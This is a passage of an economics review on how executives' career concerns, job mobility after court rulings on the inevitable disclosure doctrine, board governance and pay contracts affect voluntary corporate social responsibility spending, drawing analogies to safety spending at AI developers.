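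The sign of k is harder to establish. Holmstrom's reasoning implies that younger managers usually have stronger career concerns, so they should do more CSR than older managers if future employers reward it, and less if employers prefer quick profits. Fabrizi and colleagues found that firms with a 60-year-old chief executive had 13% higher CSR than firms with a 50-year-old one, but only after adjusting for the possibility that firms set pay and CSR together. Ross's *Corporate Socially Responsible Investments* (2015) summarises a study of 11,711 firm-years between 1992 and 2006 that found younger chief executives did more CSR. Age is a poor measure of career concerns, since older people may also have different values or more secure positions. Executives from responsible firms went on to get better jobs, which is more direct evidence that k was positive at ordinary firms, but employers who want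 a frontier AI leader may look for something else.

The model treats the chance of leaving, m, as fixed, but in the dismissal examples above it depends on the leader's decision. If every outside offer improved by the same amount, the leader in the model would choose the same s, whereas a real leader would fear dismissal less.

### A leader's own concern about harm

Some leaders may spend on safety because they don't want their products to hurt people. The model can include this with a further term, c·s, where c is how much the leader personally values one more unit of safety spending for the sake of others. The term has no weight for leaving, because the harm would be just as bad after the leader had gone. The choice becomes

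s = 4 + (mk + c) / (2(1 − m)a).

An outsider who observes only s cannot separate the two motives, because the formula adds them. With a = 1 and m = 0.3, a leader who cares only about career and money (k = 6, c = 0) spends 5.29%. A leader who cares about harm but whose future employers are indifferent to safety (k = 0, c = 1.8) also spends 5.29%, as does a leader with half of each motive.

The new term also shows how leaving can free a leader to act on personal preferences. A higher weight on leaving, m, raises spending by the leader who cares about harm, even though outside employers don't reward it, because the leader gives less weight to the firm's value. If m falls to 0.1, this leader's spending falls to 5%. A leader who dislikes caution, with c = −1.8 and k = 0, instead cuts spending from 3% to 2.71% as m rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

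Bénabou and Tirole use a similar formula for good deeds in general. With x for the size of a person's contribution, it is

U = (v + uy)·x + μ·E[v | x, y] − C(x).

Here v is how much the person cares about others, u is how much the person values money, y is the payment for each unit contributed, and C(x) is the cost of contributing x. The middle term is the value of a good image, where μ is how much the person cares about that image and E[v | x, y] is what observers conclude about v after seeing the contribution and the payment. Larger payments weaken that conclusion because observers start to suspect that the person contributed for the money. If safety spending became a well-known route to a better job, employers would therefore learn less about a leader's integrity from it, and k would shrink.

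What people do unobserved is better evidence of their motives. Bénabou and Tirole describe a study of volunteer firefighters in Vermont by Carpenter and Myers, who measured each firefighter's willingness to share money in an experiment. The more generous firefighters took part in more training, which few people see, but did not answer more emergency calls, which are much more public. Firefighters with special licence plates advertising their role answered more calls but did not train more. For an AI developer, the comparable evidence would be spending on work that it never publicises and that its leader's future employers are unlikely to hear about. This evidence would still be imperfect, because people also do good to think well of themselves.

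Wanting to think well of oneself can also reduce safety spending. In another experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe, people chose between $6 and $5 for themselves without knowing which choice would be better for a stranger. They could find out at no cost, but half chose not to and took the $6. When people knew that the larger payment would hurt the stranger, about three-quarters gave it up. Similarly, a leader who would certainly delay a model after a bad test result might put off the test.

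Another kind of evidence comes from events that change how easily executives can leave, such as the court rulings used in *Managerial Labor Market Mobility and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Jia and Gao, 2020). In the model, though, a higher m raises spending by about 0.95 percentage points for the leader who wants a better job and about 0.29 for the leader who cares about harm. Because spending rises in both cases, telling the two leaders apart would require knowing how much future employers value safety as well as whether spending rose or fell.

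## What happened at ordinary firms when executives could leave more easily?

US companies did more corporate social responsibility (CSR) after courts in their states made it easier for executives and other employees to join a rival. Two pairs of researchers found this increase but explain it differently. Jia and Gao think executives wanted to improve their chances of a better job elsewhere, while Flammer and Kacperczyk think firms wanted to keep staff and protect their secrets. If Jia and Gao are right, the outside options of an AI developer's leaders could plausibly change its safety spending. Under Flammer and Kacperczyk's explanation, the increase is evidence about competition for employees and has little to do with leaders' careers.

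### The inevitable disclosure doctrine

The inevitable disclosure doctrine lets a US court stop an employee from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably lead the employee to use the old employer's trade secrets. A trade secret is valuable information that a firm works to keep confidential, such as a formula or a pricing plan. The doctrine can apply even if the employee took no documents and never signed a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Dogan and Slater (2023) found in *The Long Shadow Of Inevitable Disclosure* that courts apply the doctrine most often to senior executives and others who know a firm's time-sensitive plans.

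The best-known case is PepsiCo v. Redmond (1995). Redmond, a PepsiCo executive who knew the company's pricing and distribution plans, accepted a job at Quaker, which made the competing drink Gatorade. The trial judge had no evidence that he had taken documents, but thought he had misled colleagues about the move. A federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him out of the new job for about five months. An executive could lose a job offer over a delay like that, and the risk of a lawsuit may stop a rival from making an offer.

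A California appeals court rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in 2002, in Whyte v. Schlage Lock. It reasoned that the doctrine would give an employer the benefit of a non-compete agreement without having paid for it, and without the employee having had a chance to negotiate. The ruling was consistent with California's policy, since 1872, of refusing to enforce most non-compete agreements. Maryland's highest court rejected the doctrine two years later, although Maryland does enforce reasonable non-compete agreements. An employer there can still restrict where an executive works next if the executive agrees in advance.

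### The rulings as a natural experiment

A talented chief executive may attract many job offers and also run a more responsible firm, even if neither causes the other, so comparing firms whose executives move often with firms whose executives stay would be misleading. The court rulings help because each arose from a dispute between one employer and one employee but changed the rules for every other firm in the state. Economists call such an event a natural experiment, since it affects some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome they want to study.

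The evidence from these rulings is valid only if they made it easier to change jobs. Flammer and Kacperczyk cite Png and Samila (2015), who found that skilled employees moved between firms 10% more in states that had rejected the doctrine. Dogan and Slater cite Klasa and colleagues (2018), who found that fewer executives moved in states that appeared to have adopted the doctrine. The rulings must also have had no other connection with CSR. Responsible firms might have campaigned for the rulings, for instance, but Flammer and Kacperczyk searched press releases and found no sign of this.

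Their example of the method compares Maryland, which rejected the doctrine in 2004, with Pennsylvania, which did not. Suppose the average Maryland firm's CSR score rose from 1.2 before the ruling to 1.6 after it (all scores here are invented). Part of the rise may have had other causes, such as an economic boom that left firms with more money to spend. If the average score in Pennsylvania rose from 1.3 to 1.5 over the same years, the estimated effect of the ruling is Maryland's rise of 0.4 minus Pennsylvania's rise of 0.2, or 0.2.

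Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The two states can start at different levels, but the method assumes that their scores would have changed by the same amount without the ruling. Flammer and Kacperczyk counted 14 states that rejected the doctrine, from Virginia in 1999 to Georgia in 2013, and estimated one equation for all firms and years:

CSR(i,t) = a(i) + b(j,t) + c(r,t) + β·R(s,t) + γ·X(i,t) + e(i,t).

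CSR(i,t) is the score of firm i in year t, and a(i) is that firm's usual level. b(j,t) and c(r,t) account for whatever happened that year across the firm's industry j and its region r. R(s,t) is 1 if the firm's state s has rejected the doctrine by year t, and 0 otherwise. X(i,t) stands for the firm's size, profitability, market valuation, debt and cash, and e(i,t) for everything else. β is the effect of the rulings.

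The scores counted the "strengths" that KLD recorded in its ratings of how each firm treated employees, customers, communities and the environment. The sample had 30,216 yearly observations of US public companies from 1991 to 2013, with an average of 1.36 strengths. After a state rejected the doctrine, its firms gained between 0.17 and 0.26 strengths, or 13% to 19% of the average. The increase was modest compared with the differences between firms, at 8% to 12% of a standard deviation.

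The timing supports the view that the rulings raised scores. Scores in the affected states were not already rising relative to those elsewhere in the year before a ruling, and they barely changed in the year of the ruling. They were 0.18 strengths higher the following year and 0.29 higher after that. A delay of a year or two is plausible because firms need time to plan and pay for new programmes.

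### Executives looking for better jobs

Jia and Gao also used difference-in-differences and found that CSR rose significantly after courts rejected the doctrine, but only at firms with more able chief executives. One would expect this pattern if the executives were seeking offers, because a weak executive attracts few offers whatever the courts decide.

The effect was weaker where chief executives held unvested equity, meaning shares or options they would forfeit by leaving too early. An executive who would lose $20 million by resigning is unlikely to leave for a slightly better offer. The effect was stronger where "external tournament incentives" were larger. These are the rewards an executive could gain by moving to a better-paid top job at another company. Economists usually measure them by how much more the best-paid chief executives in the same industry earn.

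The chief executive's age made no difference, although a simple account based on career concerns would predict a stronger effect among younger executives. But Jia and Gao also found that the added CSR made serving chief executives more likely to get a new executive post, and that retired ones obtained more seats on other companies' boards. An older executive could therefore gain from a good CSR record without wanting another full-time job.

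Fear of dismissal is another possible motive. When executives can move more freely, a board can more easily hire a replacement from a rival, so a chief executive might use CSR to win allies. Jia and Gao reject this explanation. The lack of an age difference is some evidence against it, since younger executives usually have more future pay to lose. Executives with better outside offers also lose less if they are dismissed, so they would have less reason to protect their current jobs.

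Jia and Gao also reject the idea that executives were serving the firms' owners. The effect was weaker at firms that controlled managers more closely, and the added CSR did not raise firm value. This evidence suggests that executives spent the owners' money partly to improve their own career prospects. That would be an agency problem, but employees, communities and the environment may still have benefited.

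Other evidence on executives' later jobs does not depend on the court rulings. In *Corporate social performance and the managerial labor market*, Dai, Gao, Lisic and Zhang found that chief executives were more likely to leave after a significant recent decline in their firm's social performance, and less likely to leave after an improvement. They also found that executives who left firms with strong social performance got their next executive post sooner. The departures are hard to interpret because trouble at a firm may lead it both to cut its CSR and to replace its chief executive.

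Dai and her co-authors view these rewards more favourably than Jia and Gao do. In a post for CLS Blue Sky Blog, they argue that employers treat CSR as a sign of a good manager, and they infer from the rewards that shareholders view CSR favourably overall. The two views are compatible, because a CSR programme could cost the present owners more than it earns them and still give the next employer useful information about the executive who ran it. The present owners would then be paying for information that mainly benefits someone else.

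### Firms keeping staff and secrets

After a ruling, employees who know a firm's secrets can join a competitor more easily, because the firm can no longer rely on a court to stop them. Flammer and Kacperczyk think the loyalty that CSR earns can partly replace that legal protection.

They tested whether people believe this by surveying 1,257 business school alumni of Boston University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, most of whom had worked with trade secrets. About 93% agreed that responsible practices help a firm keep employees who know trade secrets, and 64% agreed that these practices make employees who leave for a rival less likely to reveal those secrets. The respondents also imagined managing a firm just before a new law made it easier for staff to leave. About nine in ten said they would offer better benefits, such as childcare or flexible hours, and 69% said they would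 make the firm more environmentally friendly.

The survey is weak evidence of what managers do. Only about 7% of the alumni replied, and agreeing with a statement had no consequences for them. They didn't have to choose between CSR and paying staff more, as a manager with a limited budget would have to.

Flammer and Kacperczyk ran two experiments with an imaginary client list, in which participants chose whom to email in a marketing campaign for their new employer. They could use the old employer's confidential list, the new employer's shorter list, or both. Participants kept the secret only if they used the new employer's list alone. The first experiment had 585 students, and the second had 459 online workers with university degrees.

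| Former employer | Students who kept the secret | Online workers who kept the secret |
|---|---|---|
| No CSR mentioned | 29.2% | 51.1% |
| CSR of either kind | 39.5% | 65.1% |
| CSR for employees | 45.0% | 64.0% |
| CSR for communities and the environment | 33.8% | 66.1% |

Half of the participants whose employer had no CSR read extra neutral information about the employer, so that the length of the description could not explain the results. CSR made a clear difference in both experiments, but most students used the old client list even when their former employer had been responsible. When explaining their choices, 34.5% of the online workers with a responsible former employer mentioned loyalty, trust or ethics, compared with 25.1% of the other online workers.

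CSR for communities and the environment had a less consistent effect than employee benefits. It worked as well among the online workers, but among all the students its effect was small enough to be due to chance. Yet firms' scores for communities and the environment rose almost as much after the rulings as their scores for employees. A firm that only wanted to keep its staff would have less reason to fund a local charity than to improve working conditions.

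The experiments don't show whether real employees would act the same way with a bonus at stake, or whether firms had this benefit in mind when they expanded CSR. Flammer and Kacperczyk caution that students and online workers may differ from employees who hold trade secrets.

The firm-level data provide more direct support. The rulings had a larger effect in industries that spend heavily on R&D and near innovation hubs such as San Francisco and Boston, where losing an engineer to a competitor is a more serious risk. The effect was also larger where courts did little to enforce non-compete agreements, which employers could otherwise use to stop staff from joining competitors after a court rejected the doctrine. Firms in the quarter with the weakest enforcement gained 0.29 strengths, compared with 0.10 in the quarter with the strongest.

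The findings in Leung and Mao's *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) on Financial Performance* also fit this explanation. Among large and medium-sized US companies between 2002 and 2015, those that did more CSR performed better financially, and the link was stronger where the workforce was highly mobile. CSR may be worth more to a firm whose employees could easily leave. But causation could also run the other way, because profitable firms can afford more CSR.

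### Where the two explanations differ

A rise in CSR after the rulings fits both explanations, so we need the more detailed findings to distinguish between them. The table shows how well each explanation fits those findings.

| Finding | Executives want better jobs | Firms want to keep staff and secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Effect only with more able chief executives | Expected | Possible |
| Effect weaker with unvested equity | Expected | Possible |
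| Effect stronger with larger outside prizes for chief executives | Expected | Hard to explain |
| Effect weaker under stronger governance | Expected | Hard to explain |
| No gain in firm value | Expected | Possible |
| Effect larger in R&D-intensive industries | Possible | Expected |
| People keep more secrets for responsible employers | No prediction | Expected |

Some of Jia and Gao's results have other possible explanations. Able chief executives may notice sooner than others that rivals can now poach staff. A firm that gives its chief executive a lot of unvested equity may also give it to engineers, and so have less need of CSR to keep them. Unvested equity also gives the executive a stake in the share price, so the executive may have held back on CSR to protect returns rather than because leaving was too expensive.

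The CSR spending may also have helped firms even though their value did not rise. Suppose a ruling exposes a firm to $100 million of losses from departing staff and leaked secrets, and the firm spends $10 million on CSR that prevents $30 million of those losses. The firm is $80 million worse off than before the ruling, but it would have been $100 million worse off without the CSR. A researcher who looked only for a rise in value would wrongly conclude that the money was wasted.

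The results for outside prizes and governance are harder to explain as an effort to keep staff. A rival chief executive's pay has little to do with why an engineer stays, unless the same industries also pay other employees unusually well. If CSR protects a firm's secrets, a strong board should want more of it after a ruling. The main way to reconcile the governance result with this explanation is that well-governed firms may already have been doing enough CSR.

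The pattern across industries is the hardest finding to explain by executives' career motives. R&D-intensive firms clearly have more secrets to lose. Their executives may also receive more outside offers, but it isn't obvious why they would. Both motives probably contributed to the increase in CSR, but neither study shows how much came from each. A better test would use firms where only the chief executive had signed an enforceable non-compete agreement. A ruling would free the rest of the staff, but the agreement would still bind the chief executive. If CSR rose as much at those firms as at others, that would suggest the firms were trying to keep their staff and protect their secrets.

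Zuo (2025) offers a different view of managers' motives. It found that CSR was higher at firms whose insiders had longer horizons, and attributed this to good internal governance rather than an agency problem. If easier job moves shorten executives' horizons, this alone would have lowered CSR after the rulings. CSR rose in the other two studies, which suggests that other effects outweighed any such reduction.

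### What the KLD ratings count

A $1 million childcare programme and a $100 million pollution control system can each count as one KLD strength, so a 13% rise in strengths could mean a much larger or smaller rise in spending. This limits what the result can show about voluntary safety spending.

Counting only strengths could also overrate a firm that adds good programmes while behaving worse elsewhere. KLD records "concerns" too, and when Flammer and Kacperczyk subtracted these from the strengths, the effect was slightly larger, at 0.23 points. Firms therefore do not seem to have offset their new strengths with new harms of the kinds KLD records.

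A more serious problem is that a firm could raise its score by advertising programmes that already existed, because KLD compiled its ratings partly from company reports, press releases and questionnaires that it sent to investor relations offices. An executive hoping for a job offer would have a reason to advertise them, so that other companies' directors heard about the firm's good works. If executives were looking for better jobs, the errors in the ratings could therefore change when a court rejects the doctrine. Flammer and Kacperczyk acknowledge that any CSR rating contains errors, but see no reason why a court's decision should change them.

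Flammer and Kacperczyk found a similar increase in Thomson Reuters' ASSET4 ratings, which score firms from 0 to 100. The average firm scored 50.8 on social issues and 46.1 on the environment, and the rulings raised these scores by about 4 and 3 points. A quirk in KLD's scoring is therefore unlikely to explain the increase. The second set of ratings does less to rule out the possibility that firms only publicized more, because ASSET4 can also give credit for what a firm chooses to announce. Records that firms cannot easily embellish, such as measured emissions or workplace injuries, would be better evidence that their conduct changed.

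### Which states really rejected the doctrine

Lawyers and economists disagree about which states' courts have rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine. Dogan and Slater count only two states that have definitively done so, California and Maryland, while Flammer and Kacperczyk list 14. Dogan and Slater also found that finance and economics journals had published at least three different lists of adoption and rejection dates over the previous decade. The disagreement arises partly because judges often discuss whether disclosure is inevitable as a question of fact, and some researchers appear to have mistaken these discussions for rulings on the doctrine.

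The sources conflict most clearly on Ohio. Flammer and Kacperczyk treat the state as having rejected the doctrine in 2008, while Dogan and Slater list it among four states whose courts have applied the strongest form of the doctrine. In a 1978 case, a federal court in Ohio barred an executive from joining a competitor for a year and ordered his former employer to pay him $3,300 a month during that time. Ohio courts have rarely gone that far since, so an executive there might reasonably have felt freer to leave by 2008, whether or not the state had formally rejected the doctrine.

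The rulings on the longer list also vary in authority. Six of the 14 came from federal trial courts, whose interpretations of state law do not bind the state's own courts. Three more came from state trial courts. A cautious lawyer would put much less weight on any of these trial court rulings than on the decision of Maryland's highest court.

If researchers wrongly include states where little changed, they will usually underestimate the effect of a real change. They could also find a false effect if those states shared something else that raised CSR. Flammer and Kacperczyk reduced this risk by controlling for each state's economy, politics, income inequality and other relevant laws, which left the estimate at about 0.15 strengths. Using only the two undisputed states would not solve the problem, because California has so many more public companies than Maryland that the result would mostly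 reflect whatever happened in California after 2002.

Errors also arise from how the main analysis locates firms. The doctrine applies where an employee works, but the analysis uses the state of the company's most recent headquarters. Among firms with at least 80% of their operations in one state, the effect was much larger, at 0.62 strengths, as one would expect if location errors had diluted the main result. But this sample is smaller, so the true effect at these firms could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.2 strengths.

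### Comparing states that ruled at different dates

Difference-in-differences can give wrong estimates when states change their rules at different times (Baker, Larcker and Wang, *How much should we trust staggered difference-in-differences estimates?*, 2022). The standard equation compares firms in a newly affected state with all other firms, including those in states that rejected the doctrine earlier. If the earlier rulings are still changing CSR, those firms are a poor guide to what would have happened without a ruling.

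On Flammer and Kacperczyk's list, Wisconsin rejected the doctrine in 2009 and New Hampshire in 2010. If each ruling raised CSR scores by 0.1 a year for three years, scores would rise by 0.1 in both states between 2010 and 2011. Comparing New Hampshire with Wisconsin would then show no effect, even though both rulings had raised scores. If the effect faded over time instead, the comparison would exaggerate it.

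Flammer and Kacperczyk found that the effect grew from 0.18 strengths in the first year to 0.29 later, so the error probably made their main estimate too small, though the same error can affect the yearly figures. They also repeated the analysis using only firms in the 14 states. This avoids comparing those firms with firms elsewhere, which may differ from them, but it relies more on comparisons with states that had already ruled. The estimate fell from 0.17 to 0.13, which is consistent with those comparisons hiding part of the effect, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

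The late rulings add very little evidence because CSR took one to two years to change and the data end in 2013. Massachusetts, New Jersey and Washington rejected the doctrine in 2012, and Georgia did in 2013. The result therefore depends mostly on the other ten states, including Ohio. Researchers could avoid the timing problem by comparing each newly affected state only with states that had not yet rejected the doctrine, but they would first have to decide which states those were.

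## Do boards and pay contracts change voluntary responsibility spending at ordinary firms?

Tighter control of managers has lowered corporate social responsibility (CSR) at some firms, yet well-governed firms do more of it than badly governed ones. Both can be true because a manager can neglect CSR that would pay for itself while overspending on CSR that wouldn't. Firms whose executives wait longer for their pay tend to have better CSR scores, and firms that tie pay to social or environmental targets tend to score better afterwards. But executives can meet a target without reducing the worst harm their firm could cause. The drilling contractor Transocean awarded its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year one of its rigs exploded and eleven people died.

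### When executives' own stakes grew

An executive who owns 0.3% of a firm bears 0.3% of the cost of its donations but gets much of the thanks. If CSR is a perk of this kind, executives should do less of it when they have a larger stake in the firm. Cheng, Hong and Shue (2013), in *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, tested this prediction with a US tax cut of 2003, which lowered the top tax rate on dividends from 35% to 15%. Executives received no new shares, but each share now brought its owner more after tax. In their model, a manager's effective stake in the firm is

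ω = α(1 − τ)(1 + η),

where α is the fraction of the firm that the manager owns and τ is the tax rate on dividends. The last term, η, is the extra weight that the manager gives to owners' returns because shareholders are watching.

How executives react should depend on how much of the firm they own. If they get as much satisfaction from $1 million of CSR as from $2,200 in cash, the relevant comparison is between that $2,200 and what they would keep if the firm paid out the $1 million as dividends.

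| Share of the firm that executives own | Kept from $1 million before the tax cut | Kept after the tax cut | What executives prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $650 | $850 | CSR, before and after |
| 0.3% | $1,950 | $2,550 | CSR before, dividends after |
| 2.1% | $13,650 | $17,850 | Dividends, before and after |

The $2,200 is invented, but the ownership shares are the medians of the three groups Cheng and colleagues sorted their firms into. They expected the tax cut to reduce CSR most in the middle group, because executives with tiny stakes would barely notice the change and those with large stakes would already have cut most of the CSR that didn't benefit owners.

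The sample was 503 firms that were in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in 2001 or 2002. Cheng and colleagues measured CSR by subtracting the concerns in each firm's KLD rating from its strengths. The average score fell from 0.66 in the four years before the tax cut to 0.33 in the four years from 2003. Many things could have caused a general fall, so the comparison between groups matters more. By the end of 2004, scores in the middle group had fallen by 0.32 points more than in the low-ownership group (0.14 of a standard deviation) and 0.49 points more than in the high-ownership group (0.22 of a standard deviation).

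A factor that simply increases with ownership can't easily explain this pattern, because it would have put the middle group between the other two. But the evidence for a difference from low-ownership firms is fairly weak. That gap was statistically significant only at the 10% level in 2004 and had shrunk to 0.23 points by 2006, while the gap with high-ownership firms had grown to 0.64. The middle group also had slightly higher scores than the others just before the tax cut, so part of its later fall may have been a return to normal.

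A falling score doesn't necessarily mean that a firm spent less. Cheng and colleagues compared the scores with the donations of about 100 large firms and found that a score one point higher went with roughly 7% more giving. But year-to-year changes in a firm's score were only weakly related to changes in its giving, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Their test relies on changes in scores, so it is better evidence about ratings than about spending.

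In the published version, Cheng, Hong and Shue (2023) add that the market value of firms with moderate ownership rose more than that of other firms after the tax cut. This supports their view that the lost CSR had been a poor use of the owners' money. It also fits Fabrizi and colleagues' finding that executives with stronger share-based incentives did less CSR.

### When shareholders narrowly won a vote

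Shareholders can also pressure managers by voting for changes in how the firm is run. Cheng and colleagues collected data on 5,262 shareholder proposals made at S&P 1500 firms between 1997 and 2011, on matters such as takeover defences, oversight of pay, board structure and auditing. The votes don't bind the board, but earlier research found that boards are much more likely to carry out a proposal that gets just over half the votes than one that falls just short.

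A firm where 51% voted for a proposal probably differs little from one where 49% did, so the result of a close vote is almost a matter of luck. Economists call a comparison of firms on either side of such a cut-off a regression discontinuity. Cheng and colleagues found that, in the year of the vote, CSR scores grew by about 0.6 points less (a third of a standard deviation) at firms where a proposal narrowly passed than at firms where one narrowly failed.

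These proposals were meant to make boards more accountable, not to change CSR, but they also made firms less generous. The result covers only the year of the vote, and managers under sudden pressure may have postponed programmes rather than abandoned them.

If owners gain when CSR falls, they could in principle use the gain to make up for others' losses. According to the Society for Financial Studies' *Paper Spotlight*, Cheng and colleagues showed that this was unlikely in the cases they studied. It would be harder still with voluntary safety spending, because shareholders can't replace a cancelled test on an AI model that only its developer can examine, as they could a cancelled donation to a food bank.

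### Why well-governed firms still do more

Ferrell, Liang and Renneboog reached a more favourable view of CSR in a 2016 study of thousands of the world's largest companies. They asked whether firms with the usual signs of an agency problem did more CSR (Ferrell and Liang 2017, *Socially Responsible Firms*). These signs include large amounts of idle cash, which managers can spend without asking anyone, and managers' pay that barely depends on the firm's performance.

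The results were the opposite of what the perk view predicts. CSR ratings were higher at firms that held less cash, spent less on capital projects, paid out more to shareholders and carried more debt. They were also higher where executives' pay depended more on performance, and in countries whose laws protect shareholders better.

Ferrell and Liang found that firms tended to have lower CSR ratings when a dominant shareholder had more excess voting power, which is the gap between the shareholder's votes and financial stake. For example, someone with 50% of the votes but only 10% of the shares can run the firm while bearing only a tenth of any loss.

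A capable management team might produce both good governance and good CSR, in which case neither would cause the other. The 2016 study tried to address this with instrumental variables, which are outside influences that change governance but should have no other connection with CSR. The method is only as reliable as that assumption, which researchers cannot fully test.

Ferrell and Liang point out that their study measures the average effect of agency problems, while studies of a change within one country measure the marginal effect. Cheng and colleagues make the same distinction and stress that their results concern only the last dollar a firm spends on CSR.

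Suppose two firms could each spend $40 million on CSR profitably, for instance because it helps them keep skilled staff. The well-governed firm spends the full $40 million. The badly governed firm has overlooked half of its opportunities, so it spends only $20 million on profitable CSR, but it also spends $10 million on its chief executive's favourite causes. The well-governed firm therefore does more CSR, which matches what Ferrell, Liang and Renneboog found. If shareholders at the badly governed firm then win a close vote and its chief executive drops the favourite causes, its CSR falls from $30 million to $20 million, which matches what Cheng and colleagues found. The chief executive may eventually notice the $20 million of profitable CSR the firm had overlooked, but finding and building those programmes takes longer than cancelling a donation.

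Boards may also want CSR as a source of information. Outside directors depend on the chief executive for information, and a chief executive who dislikes supervision has a reason to withhold it. John, Lee and Oh (2018), in *The information value of corporate social responsibility*, argue that CSR helps because employees, suppliers and local communities tell the board more when the firm treats them well. In their model, if the chief executive refuses to answer the board's question about a project, the board can spend money on CSR and may then learn the answer from these other groups.

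Their main example is Nike, which set up a corporate responsibility committee of its board in 2001. Four of the committee's five members were independent directors. Working with employees, the committee identified the root causes of excessive overtime in Nike's supply chain. It also encouraged management to invest in a Dutch start-up that could dye polyester without water.

John and colleagues tested the idea on US firms between 1999 and 2013. Firms with more independent boards did more CSR, and the link was stronger where outsiders found it harder to learn about the firm. We would expect both results if directors used CSR to learn things that management would not tell them. But the data contain only CSR scores and no records of what directors learned, so the explanation depends heavily on the model and on cases like Nike. At firms that outsiders could understand more easily, more CSR also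 went with lower pay and more forced departures for chief executives.

### Which chief executives lost their jobs

A good CSR record seems to protect a chief executive when the firm is doing well and to make dismissal more likely when it is doing badly. Hubbard, Christensen and Graffin (2017), in *Higher Highs and Lower Lows*, studied 441 of the largest US firms between 2003 and 2008. They read newspaper coverage of 339 changes of chief executive and excluded those caused by death, illness, a merger or a move to a similar job elsewhere. They classed the remaining departures as dismissals if they looked forced, such as a sudden resignation after poor results. Their final sample had 98 dismissals.

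They then estimated the chance of dismissal in a given year from the previous year's CSR score and the firm's stock return relative to its industry's. In the table, low and high CSR mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Stock return compared with industry | Chance of dismissal with low CSR | Chance of dismissal with high CSR |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor (two standard deviations below average) | 4.8% | 14.7% |
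| Poor (one below) | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| Good (one above) | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Very good (two above) | 2.6% | 0.5% |

Hubbard and colleagues think directors interpret CSR in light of financial results. When returns are good, directors see it as a sign that the executive can satisfy everyone, but when returns are poor, they see the same programmes as a distraction from the main job.

The raw dismissal rates differ less than the table's estimates. Among firms with below-median returns, boards dismissed 6.6% of chief executives a year where CSR was above the median and 5.2% where it was below. Among firms with above-median returns, the rates were 2.5% and 2.8%. If the four groups were about equal in size, there were roughly 38 and 30 dismissals at the weaker firms, and 14 and 16 at the stronger ones. The large differences in the table therefore come from a statistical model's estimates for unusually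 good or bad years, which had few dismissals.

Other checks support the pattern. It held when Hubbard and colleagues compared each firm only with itself over time. It did not appear among chief executives who left voluntarily, as it would have if CSR were simply linked to turnover of all kinds.

These estimates also suggest that CSR is a poor way for chief executives to protect themselves against dismissal. If good and poor years are equally likely, the average chance of dismissal in the middle two rows is about 3.6% with low CSR and 4.5% with high CSR. A chief executive who fears dismissal and cannot predict next year's results would have a reason to do less CSR, while one confident of good results would have a reason to do more.

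An AI developer's board could judge safety spending in the same way. Delaying a model for safety tests looks prudent if the company keeps its customers, but if a rival takes them, directors may blame the chief executive, even if the tests were worth running.

### When executives had to wait for their pay

Companies pay executives partly in shares and options that vest, or become theirs to keep, only after some years. An executive whose shares vest next month has a strong interest in next month's share price, while one whose shares vest in four years also has to consider lawsuits, scandals and accidents that might happen before then.

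Fu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Horizon to Sustainability*, measured this wait as pay duration, the average time until each part of a year's pay vests, weighted by its value. Salary and bonus count as zero years. For example, if a chief executive receives $2 million in cash, $5 million in shares that vest in three years and $3 million in options that vest in two years, the pay duration is 2.1 years. Across 1,144 large and medium-sized US firms between 1998 and 2018, pay duration averaged 1.8 years.

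Firms with longer pay duration had higher CSR scores the following year. An increase of one standard deviation in pay duration, about a year, was associated with a score 0.13 points higher. Fu and colleagues compare this with the average score of 0.91, which makes it a 14% increase. But that score is the average number of strengths (2.5) minus the average number of concerns (1.6), and 0.13 points is about 5% of the strengths alone.

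A board that cares about the long term might choose both longer vesting and more CSR. Fu and colleagues therefore looked at shares and options due to vest in a particular year, usually under schedules that boards had set several years earlier. Firms did less CSR in years when more of the chief executive's pay was about to vest. Fu and colleagues also used an accounting change that led many firms to let options vest early in 2005 and 2006, which shortened executives' horizons for reasons unrelated to CSR. These results also suggested that pay duration affects CSR. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that none of these methods is perfect on its own.

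The proposed explanation is that CSR works like insurance for a firm's reputation. Executives who are still waiting for most of their pay have more to lose from events that damage that reputation. The link between pay duration and CSR grew stronger at oil and mining firms after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill hurt the whole sector's reputation. It was also stronger at firms with a higher risk of lawsuits or data breaches.

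Firms whose executives had pay close to vesting had lower overall CSR scores but were more likely to announce corporate donations. Executives with short horizons may give up slow, expensive programmes and keep the visible ones.

Consistent with this, Shackleton, Yao and Zuo found in *Corporate social responsibility and insider horizon* that insiders' longer horizons were more strongly linked to higher CSR where insiders had long-term pay contracts. Jia and Gao's finding that unvested equity weakened the effect of easier job moves does not contradict this, because unvested pay can both discourage executives from trying to attract other employers and give them a reason to protect the firm from slowly developing risks.

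Executives in these studies wait less than two years for their pay on average, so adding a year gives them more reason to prevent a scandal next year but little reason to fund research that might prevent an accident ten years from now.

### Pay tied to social and environmental targets

Boards can also pay executives directly for meeting CSR goals, such as lower emissions or fewer workplace injuries. For *Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria*, Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) built a database of such contracts. They found that the contracts had become more common, and that firms took a longer-term view and became more valuable after adopting them. An earlier summary of the research (Hong, Flammer and Minor, 2017) lists other effects, including better social and environmental performance, lower emissions and more green innovations.

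The rise in firm value counts against the view that CSR is only a perk for executives. If executives had used these targets to get paid for pursuing their own interests, owners should have lost money. Hong, Li and Minor found that a firm's governance helps determine whether it pays executives for CSR, and that such pay leads to more CSR. If CSR were only a perk, firms would have little reason to pay managers extra for something they already enjoy.

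Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2023) studied a much wider range of countries in *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*. ESG (environmental, social and governance) is investors' term for much the same matters as CSR. The share of firms with ESG targets in executives' pay rose rapidly. Firms that adopted the targets improved on important ESG measures but not in financial performance. This result is less favourable to owners than Flammer and colleagues' result, though it suggests that the targets did not cost owners much.

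Neither study can fully separate the effect of the pay contract from the effect of the board's reasons for adopting it. A board that has decided to cut emissions may rewrite the chief executive's contract and replace the firm's boilers in the same year. Emissions would then fall even if the contract had no effect.

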